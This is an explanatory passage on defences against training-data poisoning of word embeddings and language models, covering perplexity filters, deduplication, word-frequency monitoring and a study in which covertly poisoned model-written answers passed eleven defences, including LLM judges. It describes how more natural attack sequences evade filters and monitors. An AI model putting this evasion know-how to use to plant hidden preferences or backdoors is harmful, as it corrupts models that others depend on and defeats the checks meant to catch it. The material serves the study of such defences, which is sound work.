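In tests by Schuster and colleagues, attacks that used only 11-word lines still worked. They were somewhat less successful against GloVe and just as successful against SGNS, where the best attack already used only these lines. An attacker who planned to use both forms and didn't expect the victim to remove duplicates would probably lose more, because the repeated lines would have used up part of the size limit.

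Another common preparation step might accidentally weaken the repeated pairs. Before training, Mikolov and colleagues joined words that occur together unusually often, such as "New York", into single tokens. "Zorvex bread" fits that description very well. Wherever the program joined the two words, they would become one new token, and the algorithm would not count "zorvex" as a neighbour of "bread". Mikolov and colleagues joined such words only half the time, so part of the effect would remain.

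### Filters based on perplexity

A program can look for nonsensical sequences by their perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th word given the words before it. If the model assigns every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Ungrammatical text usually has a higher perplexity than ordinary text.

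Dataset builders already use such scores to remove low-quality web text. The pipeline in *CCNet* (2019), based on the one for fastText vectors, uses a language model trained on Wikipedia. According to *CCMatrix* (2019), which builds on *CCNet*, the last step keeps only documents with low perplexity. Dolma's builders used part of this pipeline and recorded its perplexity groups, but they chose which pages to keep with simple rules instead of a language model.

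These filters score whole documents, so one short sequence would hardly change the score. If a page has 1,000 words and a perplexity of 100, adding an 11-word sequence with a perplexity of 10,000 raises the page's perplexity only to about 105.

The type of model matters too. Mikolov and colleagues filtered Common Crawl with a unigram model, which gives each word a probability regardless of the words around it, so shuffling a sentence's words doesn't change its score. An unknown word like "zorvex" may lower the score, but the model can't detect that the surrounding words don't form a sentence.

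Schuster and colleagues tested a stricter filter that used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to score each tweet and each added sequence separately. At one threshold, the filter removed 80 per cent of the added sequences and 20 per cent of the real tweets.

This looks like a reasonable trade-off for a victim with plenty of text, but it doesn't identify an attack. If an attacker had added 250 sequences to the 45 million tweets, the filter would flag about 200 of them along with 9 million real tweets. Only one flagged text in 45,000 would come from the attacker, so nobody could check them by hand. The victim would have to discard all of them, including many with slang or new names, which may be why the victim chose Twitter.

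The researchers didn't retrain an embedding with that threshold. They did so with a harsher one that removed every text with a perplexity above the median, and with it half of the real tweets. For this test they used SGNS and a random sample of 2 million tweets. The attacker tried to make a made-up word the nearest neighbour of each of 20 common words. The researchers tested the plain attack and variants designed to read more naturally. This table compares the plain attack with the most successful variant:

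| | Plain attack | More natural variant |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change set | 41 | 81 |
| Median rank without the filter | 1 | 1 |
| Median rank with the filter | Most words got no vector | 2 |
| Words in the top ten without the filter | 95% | 90% |
| Words in the top ten with the filter | 25% | 85% |
| Average cosine without the filter | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average cosine with the filter | 0.21 | 0.63 |
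| Real tweets lost if the filter removes 80% of the sequences | 20% | 70% |

The filter blocked the plain attack for most words. More than half of the made-up words occurred fewer than five times in the filtered text, too few to get a vector. The more natural variant needed about twice as many sequences, but the filter hardly affected its results. Two other variants did worse, with median ranks of 56 and 670 after filtering.

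The attacker didn't need to know which language model the victim's filter used, so the victim gains little by keeping it secret. Schuster and colleagues also point out that this model learns from public text, which someone could poison too.

Filtering may have succeeded against the plain attack partly because the corpus was small. The change sets averaged 41 sequences, so removing about nine in ten left most words below the minimum count. The more reliable résumé attack on Wikipedia used 661 sequences on average. If a filter removed nine in ten of those, about 66 would remain, and the word would still get a vector because Carlson and colleagues used a minimum count of 20. It is unknown whether 66 sequences would also bring the word close to its target.

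Results from twenty words and one language model are weak evidence for general conclusions. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-2, and a newer one might separate the added sequences from real tweets with fewer mistakes. But perplexity measures how natural a text is, and a natural sentence can also put two words near each other. Better models should therefore help more against clumsy sequences than against careful ones.

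### Monitoring word frequencies

A victim could also compare word counts in the new corpus with those in an older snapshot and look for sudden changes. Schuster and colleagues discuss this defence and reject it based only on the counts, without running a monitor on their poisoned corpora.

A monitor would easily notice a made-up word going from zero occurrences to several hundred, but many innocent words show the same jump. Carlson and colleagues found over 700,000 words in their vocabulary from Wikipedia and newswire that were missing from the 2014 version, even after they left out numbers and words in non-Latin letters. Much of the increase comes from keeping more rare words, and comparing two snapshots a month apart would produce a much shorter list. But "zorvex" would still be hard to spot among the new names, products and misspellings on that list.

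For existing words, the result depends on how much the attacker adds. In the three attacks that hid company names, a name's count could rise by up to 2.5, 25 and 50 per cent. Schuster and colleagues argue that such increases don't amount to a spike. Their argument is convincing for the smallest increase, which had almost no effect on the solvers. A rise of 50 per cent might stand out for a word with a stable count, though news coverage could easily raise a company name's count by a similar amount. The researchers didn't measure how much the counts of company names normally vary from month to month.

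The other words in the sequences are of little use for detecting them, because adding the sequences hardly changes most of these words' counts. Repeated pairs add more occurrences of the target word, but in the translation attacks they raised its count by at most 3 per cent.

Counting word pairs would be more revealing. "Zorvex" next to "bread" might go from zero to hundreds of occurrences, and almost every other new word would have more varied neighbours. Schuster and colleagues accept that repeated pairs might cause such a spike, but reply that the attacker can leave them out and use only 11-word lines, which also gets around the removal of duplicates.

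A monitor could also look for oddities in those lines. Nouns in normal English often appear beside words such as "the", "of" or "and", but a made-up word in the plain attack might hardly ever do so. A victim could check every new word for this, though text that reads more naturally would probably pass. Nobody seems to have tried such a check.

### Defences since 2020

Since 2020, nobody seems to have published a test of a data-cleaning defence against this attack on word embeddings. Later research has concentrated on language models, where the evidence on filtering is discouraging.

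In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one language model write short answers to general questions while under instructions to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed a detectable preference for it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference. The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including a comparison of word frequencies, a language model that judged each answer, and another that rewrote every answer. None reliably stopped the attack, even when the judge was told exactly how it worked. The frequency comparison and the judge did stop poisoning attacks that were more conventional.

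These tests are only partly comparable to attacks on word embeddings. In most of them, the attacker had written all of the training examples, and the attack depended on the poisoned share of the data. The attack also worked through patterns that the researchers couldn't locate in the text. In a GloVe embedding, anything that moves an existing word has to appear in the cooccurrence counts. A victim with a clean older snapshot could compare the word's old and new neighbours directly. This wouldn't work for a made-up word, because the older snapshot doesn't contain it.
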